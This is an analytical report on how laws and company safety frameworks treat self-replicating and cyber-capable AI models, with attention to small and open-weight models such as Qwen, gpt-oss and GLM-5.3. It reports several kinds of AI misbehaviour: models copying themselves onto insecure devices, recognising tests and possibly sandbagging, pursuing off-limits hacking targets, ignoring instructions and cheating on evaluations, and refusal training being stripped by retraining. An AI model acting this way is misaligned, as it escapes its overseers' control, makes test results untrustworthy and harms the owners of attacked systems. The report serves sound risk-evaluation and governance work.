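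The American laws closely describe this kind of behaviour but don't cover it in small models. *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) includes "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, and New York's law also names cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Both laws count only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a worm made from Qwen3.6-27B might never cause that much harm. But even if a small model could, its developer would have no duty to assess the risk, because the definition applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

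The EU's power of designation is currently the only route to stronger duties, and it would be difficult to use. The Commission would have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Equivalent capability would be hard to show, because Qwen3.6-27B succeeded much less often than Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's tests. Impact might be easier, since the criteria include the number of users, but developers do not know how many people run a model after downloading it. The stronger duties would also begin only when the Commission notified the developer of its decision, probably long after the weights had spread.

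Ordinary computer crime laws would apply to a person who released such a worm, whatever the model's size. They would help much less if an agent started copying itself while doing a legitimate task, because its user might not have intended or foreseen any crime. In that case, the most useful legal duty would have been for the developer to test for this behaviour before publishing the weights.

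## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their strongest models for dangerous abilities before release, under policies called safety frameworks. These list capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. The thresholds describe what a model can do, not how many parameters it has. But the companies wrote them with frontier models in mind, so a small model can go untested because people assume it is too weak to be dangerous.

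### Deriving a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be, rather than simply pick an ability that sounds alarming. The company first builds a risk model, which traces how the AI model could lead to the harm. It then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit, and identifies the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

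Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

An invented example shows how the derivation could work for a computer worm. Suppose a company decides that its model may raise the yearly chance of an attack causing $10 billion of damage by at most one percentage point. Suppose also that 200 criminal groups would try to use the model this way, that none could succeed without it, and that each has the same independent chance of success, q. The company then needs:

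1 − (1 − q)^200 ≤ 0.01, which gives q ≤ 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

Suppose 200 groups would try to use a model to cause a catastrophe, and the company limits an average group's chance of success to 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold is the level of model skill that would give an average group that chance. If the model ran on gaming graphics cards and 2,000 groups could use it without monitoring, the limit would have to fall to 1 in 200,000 to keep the total risk the same. If the company instead hosted the model and blocked 90% of the original 200 groups, the limit could rise to 1 in 2,000. A model that more people can run unmonitored therefore needs a lower capability threshold for the same level of risk.

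Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they warn that a strict risk limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

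The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks. It considers them more closely linked to harm than compute thresholds, which may exclude smaller models with dangerous capabilities. Its main reservation is that a capability threshold alone can fail to account for how people will use a model after its release, which includes where they run it.

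### The wording at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk threshold would also need a maximum probability, which the framework doesn't set, so the company's leaders have to judge whether safeguards have made the risk small enough.

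Anthropic's policy has changed more often. Its published history lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite, version 3.0, in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table also includes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, versions 2 and 3 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: develops attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Version 2 named cyber operations as needing investigation but set no threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
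| Biological and chemical | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Version 2.1 added help to state weapons programmes; version 3 has a threshold for producing novel weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
| Autonomy | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineering assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Version 3 has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress | Speeds up or automates AI research, or reasons well enough to undermine human control |

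A model that reaches any of OpenAI's High thresholds needs stronger security, partly to prevent theft of its weights. If the threshold is for biology or cyber, OpenAI must also add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. A model that reaches the High cyber threshold also needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

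Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require a pause.

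The first part of OpenAI's High cyber threshold covers only attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The machines in Anthropic's October experiment accepted commands without a login, so they were not hardened. A small model could spread across millions of similar devices without meeting this part of the threshold. It would have to qualify under the second part, by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

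OpenAI also allows itself to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This rule applies the marginal-risk argument, so one company's open release could lead another company to weaken the safeguards on its closed model.

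A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company complies with the laws in California and the EU. It covers only models that meet those laws' definitions, which depend mainly on training compute. A small model below the legal thresholds would therefore fall outside this framework, regardless of its capabilities.

### How replication stopped being a threshold

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. A model that did well enough on autonomous replication tasks would need the stronger safeguards of ASL-3.

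*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the warning test that Anthropic later used. The test had five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and the model reached the warning line at a 50% success rate across the tasks. Under this rule, a model that succeeded in only 20% of its attempts would solve about 89% of such tasks. The rule is sensible for a warning because it detects an unreliable ability early, but the post questions whether these tasks were a good warning sign for the ability in the policy.

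Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its own preparations, but would not automatically adopt stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new version mentioned replication only in a parenthetical note. The first version also aimed to contain models, which includes stopping them from copying themselves out, while the second dealt only with security against theft.

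Version 3 dropped replication from the thresholds altogether. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave general aims, such as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. These aims do not explain why it dropped replication.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included replication under "model autonomy". The 2025 version split that category into three. AI self-improvement kept its thresholds, while replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it made the change because the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature".

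In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) strongly disliked the change and called that reason clearly untrue. He took the results of RepliBench, released the same week, as a sign that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. Other critics objected less, and another forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the research categories as a group.

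Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on hardware it rented. The February 2025 version replaced this with thresholds for reasoning that could help a model deceive its overseers.

The companies' case is reasonable for their own models. OpenAI's research category covers only replication that causes severe harm without using an ability OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by hacking would count under the cyber category. To replicate, a closed frontier model would also have to steal its own weights and find a lot of hardware, and a model that could do both would probably have crossed another threshold first.

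The case is much weaker for small open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on three easy targets in a row, though it is far worse at hacking than the best models. A small model on hijacked devices would not need to rent hardware, a step that was part of Google DeepMind's original wording. Eight months after Anthropic rewrote its policy, its own researchers warned that small models might soon be able to replicate. Those were other developers' models, which Anthropic's policy does not cover.

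Small models would now be close to reaching the old checkpoint. The 35B Qwen model from February 2026 had an estimated time horizon of about 50 minutes. If small models have since improved as fast as frontier models, their time horizon would have reached two hours around July 2026 and would reach eight hours around April 2027. This rough extrapolation from a general index suggests that the companies dropped the checkpoint at about the time it became informative for models that anyone can download.

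### Turning a failed test into a reason to wait

A capability test usually matters most when a model fails it, because the developer can then release the model with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of version 2, quotes a rule of this kind: if testing showed that a model was sufficiently below the thresholds, Anthropic would keep its ASL-2 safeguards. Written out, the argument is:

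1. Causing the harm requires ability C.
2. If the model had C, test T would reveal it.
3. The model fails T.
4. Therefore the model lacks C, and stronger safeguards can wait.

AISI published a template for "inability" arguments in 2024 to help developers show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. The template's argument is logically valid, so any error must be in one of its first three steps.

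Step 1 fails if there is an easier route to the harm. A developer might assume that a model has to rent servers to spread, and so test whether it can pass an identity check, but overlook that it could run on stolen devices. A person could also supply whatever the model lacks, for example by breaking into the first machine.

Step 2 is seldom completely true. Let s be the probability that the test reveals C in a model that has it, and suppose that models without C always fail. The probability that a model has C after failing is then:

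P(C after failing) = P(C) × (1 − s) ÷ [P(C) × (1 − s) + 1 − P(C)]

If evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has capability C, and the model then fails a test that catches 95% of models that have it, the probability drops to about 5%. If the test catches only half of them, the probability drops only to 33%, which is a poor basis for leaving out safeguards.

Weak elicitation is one reason a test might miss an ability. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. AISI has found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes both the agent's measured capability and how fast frontier models seem to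 be improving. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Small models can gain a lot from better elicitation, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it could read earlier agents' notes.

The tasks may also differ from the real situation. A model could seem harmless in replication tests on protected servers but do well against badly protected household devices. Tests also commonly overstate what a model can do. AISI noted in 2026 that its cyber ranges, simulated networks that models try to break into, lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company's network.

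Saturated tests cause a different problem, because once every strong model passes a test, nobody can use it to show that a model lacks the ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then built a new version from 20 serious flaws in the V8 browser engine that became public between June and August, because it worried that the model had seen the older ones in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports a score of 39% on the new version. The 100% score hid how much the model could still improve, and the lower score shows how much results can depend on which flaws the testers choose.

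In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, so that the case for safety did not rest only on the model's lack of this capability.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested. AISI put an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the timeline of its research. An agent that can work this out could behave differently under test or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an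 elicitation method that overcomes it, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

The same doubt applies to tests of propensity. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting but off-limits targets. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved or better at spotting a trap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how its testers will judge it.

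Finally, step 3 depends on correct scoring. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can pass without having the ability being tested, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting refusals as failures can make a capable model look weak, as it would have with the 122B model in Palisade's experiment.

### What 25 failures can rule out

Even a perfect test needs enough attempts. The older of the two 35B models in Palisade's experiment produced no working copy in 25 runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 25 failures in a row is (1 − p)^25. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

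(1 − p)^25 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113, or about 11%

A two-sided 95% interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 13%. Either figure is too high to count as an inability. At a true rate of 11%, 20 attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success, and a worm with many copies could make that many attempts in a short time.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
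|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the harness and target used in all 25 runs. The model might succeed more often with a better harness or against an easier machine. Repeating the same test would not reveal this, so testers would have to vary the targets and improve the elicitation.

A null result also goes out of date. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months by late 2025. Much of that improvement came from new models, but better harnesses and further training can also improve a model that developers have already tested. Developers can repeat the test on either a closed or an open-weight model. If the result changes, the developer of a closed model can add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies that people have downloaded.

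### When size takes the place of a test

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It tests a distilled model only if the model shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability. According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures. OpenAI's safety advisers decide the unclear cases.

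This is sound for quantisation, because rounding a model's parameters is very unlikely to give it a dangerous new skill. It is riskier for fine-tuning, since a developer could train a small model intensively on one task and make it better at that task than its parent. The rule for distilled models is also somewhat circular, because it can take a test to discover an unexpected increase in capability. The exemption in the footnote does not cover small models that OpenAI distils from a model above the High threshold, which are the small models most likely to be dangerous.

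Outside these frameworks, people make the same assumption with less justification, replacing steps 2 and 3 of the argument with "it is only a small model". Small size is evidence that a model lacks the ability, because small models do worse on average at long and difficult tasks. It therefore lowers P(C), the probability before any test that the model has the ability. Suppose it lowers P(C) to 10%. The probability would stay at 10% without a test, but would fall to about 2% if the model failed a test that detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it.

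Small models are also the cheapest to test. Each successful replication in Palisade's experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, so 299 attempts would take 150 to 300 hours if failed runs last about as long. Renting one GPU for the agent and one for the target, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would cost $600 to $1,200. Designing a good test and containing the model safely would cost much more, but a developer could reuse that work for every later model.

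### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all agents that used the model, including during training.

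On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Outside the standard benchmarks, experts had tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

Irregular's outside evaluation was more restrained. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with average success of 52% compared with 51%. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed definition and the testers used different targets. Still, OpenAI's wording requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack carried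 out from start to finish, and two successful expert tests are weak evidence for "many".

Stronger evidence came three months later in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, broke into it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

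By the same statistics, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence, under the conditions of the test. Those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders matters because Irregular had found little improvement in evasion, which the range hardly tested. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

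AISI sees the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April. It had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

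Failing a very hard test can be weak evidence of what a model is unable to do. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, for example, even though OpenAI had already rated the model High, the level at which it needs safeguards before release. A 27B model would very probably fail Zero Energy too, but that would not show whether it could spread between television boxes that don't ask for a password.

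How far OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks after agents in an earlier cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems, then continued with smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that a new version was in preparation, but the September assessment still used the 2025 criteria. The threshold did lead OpenAI to delay the model and strengthen its security before it had proof of a dangerous ability, because it could not rule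 one out.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, eight would still give someone about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on programs that check requests, monitors that can stop an agent partway through a task, and stricter treatment of risky accounts. Those protections work only while OpenAI runs the model. If someone published or stole the weights, the model would keep only its trained refusals, which users could remove with further training.

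## Testing open-weight models against a threshold: gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it needs to know what the model could do for someone who has retrained it. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is much larger and more capable. The main outside tests of it appeared in September and October 2026, when anyone could already download the weights.

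### Why OpenAI trained a harmful version of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) argues that refusal rates describe only the model as released. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge of biology. After retraining, the model beat the score that OpenAI used as its baseline for human experts.

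Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, enough to retrain gpt-oss but not to build a similar model from scratch. They simulated this attacker in two stages, using OpenAI's own training methods. First, they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% and left its general ability intact. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

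Wallace and colleagues tested whether a retrained gpt-oss would reach "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. They mainly compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

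| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
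| Outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, had not reached High in either field. The retrained model was roughly level with o3, which placed it below the High threshold in biology, but the margin is hard to judge. OpenAI had started treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only a month earlier.

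The hacking result was clearer. Training on 264 puzzles raised the model's score on the hardest ones by less than the margin of error. It failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and dropping approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but an intruder who failed hundreds of times on a live system would risk being noticed.

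None of the models completed any of the five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to complete all five, so the models probably lacked skills they would need for a real attack. But because they all scored zero, the test couldn't show which was more dangerous or help estimate how much risk the release would add.

Wallace and colleagues also admit that their agent harness, the software around the model, was basic. Their training came close to what a well-funded attacker could manage, but they did much less work on the harness. The Toronto worm, which had a purpose-built harness, later showed how much the harness can matter. A worst-case study would now also have to include a serious attempt to build a good harness.

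OpenAI also didn't test whether gpt-oss could replicate itself. Wallace and colleagues did not test self-improvement, the third ability in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far below the High threshold and that a little more training wouldn't raise it that far. The study's only real evidence about long autonomous action therefore comes from the simulated networks.

### What the test implied for the 20B model

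OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. By the memory rule, the larger model takes about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on one data-centre GPU, while the smaller takes about 10 GB and fits on a gaming card. Wallace and colleagues retrained only the 120B model because it was the more capable of the two.

That shortcut was reasonable because the two models came from the same developer at the same time. If the stronger one stayed below High with all this help, the weaker one very probably would too. But if the 120B model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to test the 20B version separately to learn whether it was safe to publish. The inference also depends on the models being closely related, so a result for gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence about a 27B model that another company trained a year later.

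The 20B model was far below the High threshold, but it later wrote attack scripts for the ransomware prototype PromptLock. Models below a threshold for severe harm can still help with a good deal of ordinary crime.

### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing the models. First, even the retrained version was below the High threshold. Second, OpenAI considered the marginal risk small. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so someone looking for help with a biological weapon would have gained little by switching to gpt-oss.

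Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with the rival models. The argument that gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do therefore applied only to biology, and the case for releasing it despite some hacking ability depended on that ability being low in absolute terms.

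Either reason can hold without the other. A model might be well above the High threshold and still add almost no risk, because an equally dangerous model is already public. That situation was hypothetical in August 2025 but became a practical question a year later.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company defended open release as an "open shield" while admitting that it would lose control of the model once it released the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

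Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's activity, and train the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models best at hacking.

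Anthropic published its own analysis at the end of September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. They conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete working exploits by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts:

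| Model | Working exploits | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 attempts | 12.2% | 9.4–15.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 attempts | 13.7% | 10.7–17.3% |

If the two models were equally good, a gap this large or larger would appear in about half of all such comparisons. The test therefore doesn't show that either model is better, though it doesn't prove they are equal. The intervals treat every attempt as independent. If the 410 attempts included repeated attempts at the same flaws, the true uncertainty is greater.

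Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past, and anyone who has the weights can remove them altogether.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it gains if governments and customers come to see open release as reckless. That is a reason to look for other measurements. Fasano and colleagues note that on 17 September CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The testing company Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to develop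 attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) lists a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Z.ai has some interest in reporting a high score, but this score also led it to delay its own product. People disagree about how much harm will follow, but nobody seriously disputes that the model is good at this kind of task.

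Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same evaluation. Ignoring instructions is evidence of the model's propensities, which the exploit tests do not measure, and it matters more when people can run the model without a company monitoring it. Cheating also makes the model's test scores harder to trust.

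### Did the release lead to attacks?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic a week later. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco's summary of the argument, this weakens the case for banning open models.

The small number of reported attacks in the month since GLM-5.3's release counts against anyone who expected disaster within days. Epoch AI makes a similar point about GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when OpenAI launched it. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts, so its record is weak evidence about an open-weight model. A month is also too short to settle the question, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model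 and victims need time to notice attacks. Even then, investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and Z.ai has no record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on rented servers. Reported attacks would therefore be few at first whether or not GLM-5.3 is harmless.

The more useful comparison may be how much time defenders had. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations, which Fasano and colleagues say used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those organisations had four to five months before a model with similar skills became public. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have been about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, so on that trend frontier models would have reached its level around November. If the near-tie in Anthropic's test holds more widely, an open-weight model reached that level about three months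 before the trend implied even a closed model would.

### The same size as its predecessor

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of a model becoming more dangerous without becoming larger. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), explains that the model shares its base with GLM-5.2, released in June. All the improvement came from post-training, the training done after the main run.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
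|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws, 6 hours per task) | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long tasks at a command line) | 4.6% | 28.3% |

These are the developer's results, and differences in harness or settings could account for part of the change, but the Japanese evaluation supports the general size of the jump. A rule based on parameter count or required hardware would have treated the two models identically. The choice of test also matters, because CyberGym alone would have shown only a modest improvement. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, and the big change was in exploiting them.

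Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company had expected as it scaled up post-training. If so, even the developer could not have predicted this growth from the model's size or its predecessor's scores.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take 376.5 GB, about 24 times the memory of a 16 GB laptop. They would need five 80 GB data-centre GPUs or twelve of the largest gaming cards. At 8 bits, the weights take 753 GB, too much for a standard server with eight of those data-centre GPUs. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, but its weights still take 160 GB at 4 bits.

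Running GLM-5.3 doesn't require the resources of a large company. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, an eight-GPU server costs $16 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford. The model card recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user can download a model many times and many who download it will never run it. Although GLM-5.3 is open and can be run locally, a cloud company or data centre will often own the hardware and may be able to cut off a customer it catches misusing the model.

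### How Thinking Machines decides what to publish

Thinking Machines, the American company founded by Mira Murati, faced the same decision in July 2026 with a model nearer the middle of the field. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that it has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A second model, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion parameters and would need 138 GB even at 4 bits.

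Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company would release a model in stages. A release can begin with access for a few selected users, widen to a monitored public service, and end with publication of the weights. Before publishing the weights, the company can also let customers retrain the model on its machines without receiving them. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. That evidence should cover both the model and the conditions at the time of release, such as whether defenders have had time to patch their systems, so a model that is too risky to publish today could become safe to publish later.

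The company tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and misuse, and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage, which OpenAI had not examined in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. The company also trained versions of Inkling that no longer refused harmful requests, and found them comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

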